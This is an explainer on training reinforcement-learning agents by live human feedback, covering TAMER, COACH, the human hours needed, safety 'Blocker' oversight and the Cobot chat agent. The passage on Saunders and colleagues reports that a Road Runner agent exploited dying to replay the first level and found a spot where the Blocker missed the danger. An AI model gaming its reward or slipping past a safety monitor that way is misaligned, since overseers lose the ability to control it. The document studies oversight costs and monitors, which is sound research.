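# Limits of training AI agents by live human coaching when human attention is scarce

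## How a person trains an agent by live coaching

In live coaching, a person trains a computer program or robot by watching it act and signaling approval or disapproval as it goes. The signal can be a key press, a spoken "good" or "bad", or anything else a computer can turn into a number. Live coaching is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. The score usually comes from a formula somebody wrote in advance, but in live coaching it comes from the person while the program is running, so new signals stop as soon as that person looks away.

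Live coaching is modelled on animal training. A dog trainer rewards rough attempts at a trick first and better ones later, without having to explain what the dog did wrong. Researchers hoped that people who cannot program could teach machines the same way, and this has worked fairly well for short sessions on simple behaviours.

### The basic terms, on a small grid

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, compared training methods on a grid eight cells wide and five high. The learner starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner without entering the six cells between them. The shortest allowed route takes nine moves, going up one cell, right seven and down one.

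The *agent* is the program that makes the moves. The *state* is its current situation, which here is just the cell it is in, and an *action* is a move it can make from there. In the start corner, only up and right take the agent to another cell. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often expressed as probabilities, such as going up half the time and right half the time from the start corner. *Environment reward* is a score that the task itself supplies, with no person present. On this grid it is +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on a forbidden cell and 0 for everything else.

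Late reward counts for a little less than immediate reward. Each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ, say 0.99. Suppose the agent already moves perfectly from every cell except the start corner. If it goes up, the 5 points arrive on the ninth move and are worth 5 × 0.99⁸ = 4.61 at the start. If it goes right, it loses a point immediately, climbs back to the clean row and still arrives on the ninth move, for a total of 3.61. These totals are *action values*. The action value Q(s,a) is the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *state value*, V(s), averages the action values according to how often the policy picks each action. If the agent is equally likely to go up or right from the corner, V is 4.11 there.

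The *advantage* of an action is the gap between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

For the coin-tossing agent, going up has an advantage of +0.5 and going right has an advantage of −0.5. Once the agent has improved enough to go up nine times out of ten, V rises to 4.51 and the advantage of going up shrinks to 0.1, although the move is just as good as before. If the agent always goes up, the advantage of going up is zero.

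An agent that learns only from the environment's reward has to reach the goal by chance and then work out which of its many earlier moves deserve credit. A person watching can see right away whether a move was right. Knox and Stone (2009) built their method on this observation in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They treat the trainer's feedback as a direct label on what the agent has just done, because an attentive trainer has already considered the move's long-term effects.

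Adding up the trainer's signals like ordinary reward is therefore a bad idea. If every correct move earns a point, an agent that maximises its total does best by never finishing. It can step off the route, step back on and collect the same praise again. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, when a simulated trainer praised each correct move on the grid. The two main designs for live coaching avoid this problem in different ways.

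### TAMER: predict the trainer, then please the prediction

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced it with the game Tetris as the test. The agent keeps a *feedback model*, Ĥ(s,a), which predicts what signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. At each time step the program does the following:

1. It reads the trainer's signal h. If h is zero it changes nothing, since the trainer may be distracted, or satisfied and gone.
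2. Otherwise it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s,a), for the move under judgement.
3. It adjusts the weights of the model: wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ. Here the fᵢ are numbers that describe the move (its features), and α is a step size.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction in the new state.

The simplest model has one weight for each pair of cell and move, all starting at zero. In this example, α = 0.2. The agent goes up from the start corner and the trainer presses +1. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, so Ĥ(start, up) becomes 0.2. Ĥ(start, right) is still 0, so after this single press the agent goes up every time it is in that corner. A second approval produces an error of 0.8 and raises the estimate to 0.36. But an approval weaker than the model predicts produces a negative error and lowers the estimate, which is one cause of TAMER's tendency to forget.

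Knox and Stone's own models shared features between situations, which is much of the reason they learned quickly. Suppose one feature marks any move that lands on a forbidden cell. A single disapproval sets that feature's weight to −0.2 and lowers the prediction for all six forbidden cells, including five the agent may never have entered.

This form of TAMER does not deliberately explore. Knox and Stone found that it rarely needs to, because when a trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the agent's predicted feedback for that action eventually falls below its prediction for some alternative, which the agent then tries. This works only if the trainer knows that a better alternative exists.

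### COACH: move the policy itself

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses each feedback signal to change the policy directly, without a feedback model. MacGlashan and colleagues designed it after an experiment in which people judged the same action differently depending on the agent's earlier behavior. The researchers concluded that a signal is closer to an advantage than to a fixed grade for the action.

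Feedback based on the advantage resembles a sensible animal trainer's, as MacGlashan and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper. As the probability of a good action approaches 1, V(s) approaches Q(s,a) and their difference, the advantage, goes to zero, so praise fades once the agent has learned the habit. A middling action has a positive advantage while the agent usually does something worse, and a negative one after the agent has learned something better. Animal trainers do the same on purpose when they reward a half-right trick and later stop accepting it.

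The update rule is

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where f is the trainer's signal, π(s,a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers behind the policy. The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Approval moves θ that way and disapproval moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the fact that common actions come up for judgement more often. If the signals equal the advantage on average, these steps climb towards higher expected reward until they reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. In practice trainers cannot look inside the agent to see its policy, and have to guess at it from what the agent does.

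On the grid, MacGlashan and colleagues used α = 0.05 and a softmax policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its θ. Both θ values in the start corner begin at zero, so up and right each have a probability of 0.5. The agent goes up and the trainer presses +1. The gradient of the probability of going up, divided by that probability, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for θ(up) and −0.5 for θ(right). So θ(up) rises by 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025, θ(right) falls by the same amount, and the probability of going up rises from 50% to about 51.2%.

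That is a very small step compared with TAMER's. With approvals alone, it would take about a hundred before the agent had a 90% probability of going. The trainer in this test was simulated, so it could keep pressing without using anyone's attention. With human trainers, designers need larger steps or ways to apply one press to many moves. COACH's advantage is that zero feedback means no change, and any approval, however faint, strengthens the action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still classifies the two designs separately, because TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback while COACH acts on the gradient.

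### Late signals and long sequences

A trainer's feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event the trainer means to judge, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, where Knox and Stone's agents placed less than one piece per second. But a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds will have made about 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrives.

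TAMER spreads the credit over recent steps. The designer assumes a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and each step receives a share equal to the probability that the trainer meant that step. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, Knox and Stone's agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a step ends just as the press arrives, it gets no credit. The step before it overlaps the 0.4-second window by 0.1 seconds and gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program then averages the features of these steps, weighted by their shares, and makes one update using that average.

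COACH simply looks back a fixed number of steps, d. On the robot described below d was 6, or 0.198 seconds. To reach further back it uses an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the directions in which recent moves would push the policy:

e ← λ × e + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1, and s and a are the state and action from d steps ago. On the grid with λ = 0.9, approval on reaching the goal would still credit the first of the nine moves at 0.9⁸, or 43% of full strength. At 33 milliseconds per step, λ = 0.95 halves the credit about every half second. With λ = 0.9999, the halving takes nearly four minutes, so one press can reward everything the robot did in a short session. MacGlashan and colleagues used the short trace (λ = 0.95) for ordinary presses of +1 and −1, and the long trace (λ = 0.9999) for a special +4 press.

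Some later systems changed the interface instead. In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers hover a mouse over a scale throughout, which gives a continuous value at every step. The program assumes the same constant feedback delay for every trainer.

### Different trainers, different signals

Because no one can be sure in advance what a trainer's presses will mean, MacGlashan and colleagues ran each algorithm on the grid 99 times under each of several simulated feedback styles. When the trainer labelled each move as right or wrong, TAMER and COACH both did well, with TAMER slightly ahead. When the feedback was the true advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 episodes. When the feedback was only the task's sparse reward, TAMER could fail to learn, and COACH did poorly without an eligibility trace. With a trace of λ = 0.9, COACH reached reasonable behaviour, but more slowly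 than Q-learning.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analyzed the same question mathematically in a workshop paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They considered a trainer who reports the immediate reward of each move, one who reports only whether the move matches a target policy, and one who reports the advantage. They object that COACH ignores the discount factor and behaves as if γ were 1. In their five-state example, turning left leads to about 14 points in the long run and turning right leads to about 10 points quickly. Turning right is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH still settles on turning left. They conclude that COACH converges under the first two kinds of feedback, but possibly to a poor policy. The paper is inconsistent about advantage feedback. The abstract lists it among the cases where COACH can behave suboptimally,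 but in the body they accept the original argument that COACH should converge there.

Their remedy, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ raised to the number of steps since the episode began, and drops the decay λ. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. I would not lean on this too hard as a promise about people, to put it in the terms of a sceptical reader: 

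the proofs assume a trainer who gives exactly the specified signal at every step, and nobody does. What the basic proof guarantees is a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat spot that is not a peak), whereas the argument for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy. That argument also counts a point for every correct step for ever. In a task that ends at the goal, an agent that adds up such points could still gain by dawdling. And Shah and colleagues themselves note that, on the behavioural evidence, people seldom give one-step reward as their feedback.

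### What other kinds of teaching ask of a person

In live coaching, the trainer must recognise good behaviour when it happens and say so within about a second, but need not be able to do the task. Knox and Stone argued in 2008 that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, and that some machines, such as helicopters, are too hard for most people to steer at all. This was an intuition they did not measure, but it is plausible.

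With demonstrations, the person does their work before the agent is trained. They perform the task, and the agent learns to copy the recording. The person therefore has to be good at the task, and ordinary people may not be. In the driving study in *InterPReT* (2026), some participants could not reliably finish the track and instead recorded separate demonstrations of different stretches. One participant's trained agent drove worse than a policy that always steered left.

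In a takeover, the person briefly controls the agent directly to correct it. This may be needed at any point in the agent's attempt, so the person has to watch throughout and know how to steer. In the user study of *BlenDAgger* (2026), participants practised with a hand controller, then drove the robot through the task twice and rehearsed each of two takeover methods twice, in a two-hour session. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods need constant vigilance, and that fatigue and cost limit how long training can continue. Live coaching also requires the person to keep watching, though a missed press is usually less serious than a missed takeover.

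Offline comparisons remove the time pressure, so there is no reaction delay to correct for. The person looks at two recorded or simulated attempts and picks the better one, and the program fits a reward model to the choices. In the *CRED* study (2026), 25 participants each answered six such questions per task, choosing between robot paths drawn as arrows on a picture. But someone has to produce the pairs first, which makes the approach unsuitable when an agent has to adapt on the spot, as Ji and Chen point out in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025).

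*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes binary ratings as quick and easy to give, but so coarse that the agent needs more of them.

### What short sessions have achieved

Coached agents typically learn quickly at first but are later overtaken by other learning programs, as early Tetris results show. In Knox and Stone's 2009 study, nine people trained TAMER agents, and after two practice runs their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The learning programs used for comparison had barely begun to learn by then. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, but most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

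COACH's best-known success is on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. MacGlashan and colleagues taught it five behaviours in under two minutes each, including time to check that the behaviour worked. In one, the robot approached a pink ball when far from it and backed away when near. In another, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a +4 press for the whole sequence. The robot then went to the cylinder with no ball in sight. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons.

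Two minutes is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked. The robot had five actions, and the researchers had hand-built the image features that identified the ball and the cylinder by colour.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's hand-built features and simple linear model with a neural network that takes the screen of the Atari game Bowling as input. To save human time, they trained the image-processing part of the network beforehand on screens from random play. They also stored every signal for reuse, and the network made about ten updates from stored signals for every four triggered by new ones. Because they did not know which moment a trainer meant, they let each signal apply to anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier.

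Nine people played two games, practised coaching for ten minutes and then trained an agent for fifteen. A session produced on the order of 1,000 signals, or about one a second. On average the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better at the game than their trainers. Standard deep reinforcement learning had failed to learn a successful policy for Bowling even with 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game gives so little reward along the way. Bowling suits coaching unusually well because it has four actions, rounds are short, and a watcher can tell quickly whether a throw was good.

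After the TurtleBot and Bowling results of 2017 and 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks, as Warnell and colleagues had done for TAMER. In this version, Deep COACH, the policy is a neural network that takes raw pixels as input. Its image encoder is trained in advance on 10,000 pictures and then frozen. Deep COACH stores short windows of experience, each ending in a signal from the trainer, and replays them. The policy has usually changed by the time of the replay, so the program weights each stored action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

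Deep COACH also adds a training term that keeps the action probabilities close to equal, and its agent always takes the most likely action. In the small grid, raising the probability of "up" from 50% to 51.2% is hardly visible if the agent picks at random according to the probabilities, but an agent that always takes the most likely action will go up every time. Arumugam and colleagues wanted trainers to see their signals take effect, because people who see no change get frustrated and give up.

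Deep COACH agents learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the walls clockwise in a room in the video game Minecraft, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 signals. The original COACH, which uses a linear policy, failed to generalise on the first task. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but it needed many signals before its behaviour changed, and it kept stopping on patrol. Two of the authors did all the training, and they slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. They left tests with untrained people to later work.

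## How many human hours live coaching takes

Ten or fifteen minutes of coaching were enough for Atari Bowling and two simple tasks in Minecraft. But agents often need thousands of attempts to learn a task, and a person who has to watch all of them can spend many hours coaching.

### The basic sum

If a person makes N judgements and each takes t seconds, the human time is

H = t × N

A live trainer also has to watch the stretches where there is nothing to judge, so for live coaching it is easier to count the watching:

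H = E × L

If a trainer coaches every episode live, the time required is the number of episodes multiplied by the length of each. An agent that needs 10,000 episodes of 15 seconds each would require 150,000 seconds of coaching, or about 42 hours. A ten-minute session covers 40 episodes, so the trainer would need 250 sessions.

Forty-two hours is roughly a working week. A company could pay for that, but it is a lot to ask of someone who has just bought a robot. The real total would probably be higher, because the sum leaves out breaks, practice and time spent resetting the task. If the trainer needs slow motion, the watching time grows by the same factor. Arumugam and colleagues ran Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed, which would turn 42 hours into 208. Researchers also like to train an agent many times with different settings, and every repeat needs the person again. Warnell and colleagues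 compared two assumptions about the trainer's delay in Bowling, but chose their other settings by intuition because human data was so hard to collect.

Skipping some episodes doesn't help the trainer much with TAMER or COACH alone, because these agents learn only from the trainer's signals and learn nothing new from an episode that nobody watches.

### Why faster computers do not help

Simulated robots can now learn to walk in less time than a coaching session takes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) took 15 minutes on a single graphics card to train human-shaped robots to walk on rough ground while the simulator kept pushing them. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained one of the same robots to walk in simulation in 46 seconds, using four cards, each more powerful than the one in the earlier study.

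These programs are fast because they run thousands of copies of the robot at once, and a formula scores every step of every copy. Bohlinger and Peters used 4,096 copies. If each copy runs for 20 seconds, the longest episode that Seo and colleagues allowed in their walking tasks, watching them all one after another would take a person almost 23 hours for a single round. Much of the 46-second training happens inside a learned model of how the robot moves, which runs about 65 times faster than the simulator, without displaying anything.

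A live trainer takes most of this speed away. People need a fraction of a second to react, so the agent has to act at a pace they can follow, and a computer that is a hundred times faster still leaves 42 hours of watching. Putting several copies on one screen would help a little, perhaps, but then each press has to indicate which copy it is about, and the trainer misses what the others are doing in the meantime. (It is easier to supervise several robots that mostly work alone and call for help when they need it.)

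Atari games show the same gap. At the roughly 20 steps a second that Warnell and colleagues used for Bowling, a person would need 29 days without a break to watch the 50 million steps of a standard learning program. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They doubted that COACH-style training, where the agent learns only while someone gives feedback, could work for Atari.

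The researchers avoided continuous supervision by having contractors compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The clips covered less than 1% of what the agent did, and the agent practised against a reward model fitted to the contractors' choices. A comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. That time depends on the number of comparisons, so the agent can practise for longer without more human work.

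### What it costs to check every step

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out the human time needed for a related job, stopping an agent from making even one serious mistake while it learns. In their experiments, an untrained agent played an Atari game that was slowed down so that a person could keep up. The person gave no praise, but saw each move before it took effect and could block it. When the person blocked a move, the program substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The agent learned everything else from the game's score.

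The program also stored every observation and whether the person had blocked the move. After about four hours, the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The person then left, and the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. All of these can be avoided at the last moment, so the person (one of two authors) needed no skill at the game.

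Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well, and in Road Runner supervision cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier Blocker had failed in Road Runner after 16 million frames, because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and it found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Such a large improvement from 20 minutes of work suggests that careful labels can help more than extra hours of human time.

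Supervision has to continue after the agent has learned the game. Saunders and colleagues also tested a Pong agent that received penalties for a forbidden move but wasn't blocked from making it. The agent never quite stopped making the move, because it kept forgetting how bad it was. Even after an ordinary agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making that move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. Unlike a person, a program can keep watch throughout.

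For the human time C, Saunders and colleagues give the formula

C = t_human × N_all

where t_human is the average time a person needs for one observation and N_all is the number of observations. They put the floor for t_human at 0.1 seconds. The Blocker also needs enough examples of catastrophes, and the person has to sit through all the safe moves in between, so they rewrite the formula as

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

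Here N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each one. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. Multiplied out, this is 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours. (The paper gives the duration as 4 hours in some places and 4.5 in others.)

Collecting the 120 examples took only four hours because the untrained agent kept moving its paddle toward the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Even for a task this simple, collecting the same number of examples from an agent that already behaved like that would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days around the clock or 333 eight-hour working days.

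Saunders and colleagues also extrapolate to Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which the agent can die by walking off a ledge. Learning programs of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and the researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. They don't show the calculation, but it holds up, since even at 0.1 seconds per frame the viewing would take about 347 eight-hour days. At the pace of the Pong experiment, it would take more than seven years of eight-hour days. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to something as varied as Minecraft.

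The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge depends on how slowly agents learned in 2017, so a more efficient agent would lower it. In Pong, however, a better agent requires more hours of supervision. This problem arises only when the trainer's job is to catch rare mistakes, because a trainer who can also approve of good moves doesn't have to wait for bad ones.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula for simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles. The tasks included a puck that moves to a target, a two-part arm that reaches for one and a four-legged "ant" that walks past barriers. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, an eighth of the time in Pong, because the person only had to mark the obstacle itself as unsafe, without thinking ahead. The oversight still took about 3 hours for the puck and the arm, and about 5 hours for the ant. If the 0.1-second figure is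 right, that means about 108,000 and 180,000 labels, compared with about 20,000 in Pong.

They kept ρ low by hiding the penalty for collisions during the oversight phase, so that the agent wouldn't quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and by sometimes starting the agent right next to an obstacle. Both tricks work well in a simulator. With a real robot, someone would have to pay for the collisions, or at least stand ready to prevent them.

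These hours are easier to accept partly because the labels can be reused. The Pong Blocker, trained on four hours of human labels for one agent, also stopped every catastrophe by agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

### Getting more out of an hour

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had volunteers help train agents over 30,000 episodes of Pac-Man, with each run taking 1 to 1.5 hours. That is more than five episodes per second, too fast for anyone to follow, so the volunteers saw only a small part of the training closely. The agent learned from the game's own score the rest of the time, so the short runs don't contradict the calculations above.

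The researchers aimed for human input on 1% of the steps, and an on-screen counter showed volunteers the percentage so far. A key slowed the game enough for them to react. The program repeated a volunteer's last input until it changed, so one press could cover many steps. This suits Cart-Pole, the study's other task, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, because the correct advice stays the same while the pole is falling to the right. But when the pole swings back, the repeated advice is wrong until the volunteer notices.

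Even with these aids, the study took 50 to 75 human hours, as ten volunteers each did five runs of 1 to 1.5 hours. The Pac-Man board was only five squares by five, with two pieces of food and one ghost. On a larger standard board, a run took about 11.3 times as long, or some 17 hours, which Yu and colleagues judged impractical for human trainers.

The timing and quality of the input mattered too. In Pac-Man, input concentrated at the start of training worked better than input spread throughout or saved for the end. In Cart-Pole tests with a simulated trainer, the agent learned faster than it did from the score alone when it received advice on 1% of the steps and the advice was right 80% of the time. When it received advice on every step but the advice was right only half the time, it learned more slowly or not at all. Real volunteers gave only a slight benefit in Cart-Pole, and Yu and colleagues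 attributed this to the mental effort and the errors it caused.

Reviewing recordings is another way to make better use of a trainer's time. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) reports a user study in which an agent played a car-racing game, with each attempt capped at 1,000 steps. After every ten attempts, the trainer spent about five minutes watching a replay of one and marking moves as good or bad, and could pause the replay or change its speed. Trainers gave an average of 2,405 signals in a total of 30 minutes, or one every 0.75 seconds. Each signal applied to a 1.8-second stretch of play, so one judgement labelled many frames.

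With EXPAND, the method being tested, the person also pointed out which objects mattered. Software outlined the cars and lanes automatically, and the person only had to remove irrelevant ones or fix mistakes. The program then made extra training examples by blurring everything except the relevant objects. People still gave 2,026 signals in the half hour, and the agents did clearly better than those trained on good-or-bad signals alone. The test was small, with three runs of each method on one game, but the explanations seem worth the extra time, which was about 0.14 seconds per judgement.

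These agents also learned from the game's score. Replays are not quite live coaching, since the agent doesn't change while the person is watching, but they let the agent play the other nine attempts as fast as the computer allows.

### When the cost is acceptable

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that robotics studies most often measure human feedback by the number of data points. That number gives little idea of the human time involved without the time each judgement took, so the table gives both. I calculated the number of labels for the simulated robots, the seconds per signal for Bowling and car racing, and the total for the clip comparisons from the other reported figures.

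| Study and task | What the person judged | Seconds per judgement | Judgements | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues, Bowling | Live play | 0.9 | about 1,000 | 15 minutes |
| Guan and colleagues, car racing | Replays | 0.75 | 2,405 | 30 minutes |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | Pairs of short clips | 3–5 | 700 | 35–58 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues, puck or arm | Every step | 0.1 | about 108,000 | 3 hours |
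| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | Every step | 0.8 | about 20,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Xu and colleagues, ant | Every step | 0.1 | about 180,000 | 5 hours |

All of these fit into a day's work, as the researchers intended when they chose the tasks. Live coaching is practical when the agent can learn the task in that time. At 15 seconds per episode, an hour covers 240 episodes, so the agent has to learn within a few hundred short episodes. It helps if each episode contains only a few decisions that matter, as a Bowling throw does.

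A good starting policy also saves the trainer a lot of time, because they don't have to coach the agent through the stage where it does almost everything wrong. Several of the robotics studies in the scoping review trained the robot before involving people, often in simulation, and used human feedback only to refine what it could already do.

Liu et al. report times for a method that combines 20 recorded demonstrations with human takeovers on a real robot arm. Reaching 50 successes in 50 attempts took 6 minutes for plugging in a USB connector, 8 for a power plug, 45 for opening a drawer and between 48 and 70 for hanging up each of three objects. That is about four hours for all six tasks, not counting the demonstrations. A version with the demonstrations but no takeovers failed all 50 attempts at the power plug after the same 8 minutes. The objects always started in the same place, and a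 robot working in a messy kitchen would need more human time.

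## How feedback changes over a long session

Trainers tend to give plenty of feedback at the start of a session and much less later. MacGlashan and colleagues cite three earlier studies with this pattern, and note that fatigue is only one possible explanation. The calculations above don't account for this decline, because they treat every hour of coaching as equally productive.

### Four reasons to stop pressing

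A trainer may give less feedback over a long session because they are tired and can no longer follow the agent closely. A bored trainer could still follow it but would rather do something else. A satisfied trainer stops giving feedback because the agent now does what it should. Some trainers deliberately give less feedback while still watching for mistakes, as dog trainers do when they stop giving treats for a trick the dog has mastered.

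Suppose a trainer presses the feedback button 60 times in the first ten minutes and 15 times in the last ten. The trainer may be tired, bored, satisfied with the agent, holding back on purpose, or some mixture of these. The log doesn't show which, because it contains only the presses and not what the trainer was doing in between. Each reason calls for a different response. A tired trainer needs a break, a bored one needs a more interesting task, and a satisfied one can stop. If the trainer is holding back on purpose, the designer should leave things as they are.

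When a trainer stops giving feedback, the agent's performance helps a little in working out why, since a trainer is unlikely to be satisfied with an agent that keeps failing. But trainers also stop when they think the agent won't get any better, as most of the Tetris trainers in Knox and Stone's 2009 study did. A better test would be to have the agent make an obvious mistake. A trainer who is holding back as a teaching method should object at once, whereas one who has stopped watching will miss it.

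### Five months in a chat room

Cobot was a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public chat room that usually held five to twenty people. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) let the program speak up on its own every few minutes and let anyone reward or punish it for what it did.

Cobot chose among nine actions. It could stay silent, raise one of several topics, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people to each other, or start a "roll call", a local word game in which one person announces something, such as being tired of a news story, and others join in. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and the program also counted gestures such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals. It learned each user's preferences separately and acted on a mixture of those of whoever was in the room.

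Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, and only 15 gave 50 or more. One of the 15, User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total.

Average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. Users also gave less total feedback per action, counting both rewards and punishments. If they had come to dislike what Cobot did, punishments should have replaced the rewards. Isbell and colleagues explain the declines by saying that people's tastes change as they get used to things and that satisfied people stop giving feedback.

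Evidence for the second explanation comes from two of the most dedicated trainers. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for M 99% of the time. User S liked comments about the room, and Cobot learned to choose them for S 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had picked evenly among its actions. Both users gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they wanted.

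This is good evidence that an agent can be learning well while its average reward falls, but it doesn't rule out boredom. User M may have tired of roll calls, or of typing "reward". Another user, User O, especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several. LambdaMOO's users also valued novelty highly. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that when Cobot first offered them statistics about who talked to whom, some time before the training experiment, the share of Living Room events directed at it jumped from 3 in 1,000 to more than 50 in 1,000.

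Because average reward was misleading, Isbell and colleagues instead compared the policy Cobot had learned for a user with the rewards that user had given each action, and checked whether Cobot acted differently when the user was in the room. For User M, the policy matched the rewards closely, and Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever M was present.

### Judging the agent against its own past

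A trainer who holds back on purpose is comparing each action with what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people make this comparison by asking participants recruited online to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that included treats at one end and a mild electric shock at the other.

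The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, but the dog was following a script. For the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants saw the same first step.

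People whose dog had been bad gave that step an average of +9.8, with a median of 24. Those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8, and those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3. Only the differences between the bad-dog group and the other two groups were statistically significant.

The change of sign is consistent with people reporting the advantage, since the detour is better than walking through green squares but worse than the shortest path. The ratings of the alright dog fit this explanation less well, because it did exactly what it had done before, so the advantage of its first step was zero, but it got the lowest average rating. People may have been losing patience with a dog that had not improved in two rounds. Their feedback depended on the dog's past behaviour, but the advantage describes their feedback only roughly at best.

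If people judge an agent against its usual behaviour, it makes sense for their praise to thin out. On the small grid from the first section, the advantage of going up shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 as the agent learned to do it. Suppose a trainer only bothers to press when the advantage is bigger than 0.2 in either direction. The praise then stops once the agent goes up 80% of the time. A wrong turn at that point has an advantage of −0.8, so it still draws a disapproval, and the few presses that remain are all corrections. (A satisfied trainer who still objects to the occasional mistake would leave the same log.)

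MacGlashan and colleagues recommend that trainers stop giving feedback when the agent does well and resume when it doesn't, because this saves effort and needs no separate training and testing phases. COACH is designed for this, but with TAMER, weak approval can lower the value the agent assigns to a good action. In one test of TAMER, they gave a TurtleBot a burst of rewards for staying put when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed put, but it drove forward after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying.

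The dog experiment lasted only three short rounds, so it shows how people judge an agent while they are paying attention but provides little evidence about whether that attention lasts an hour.

### Watching for rare events

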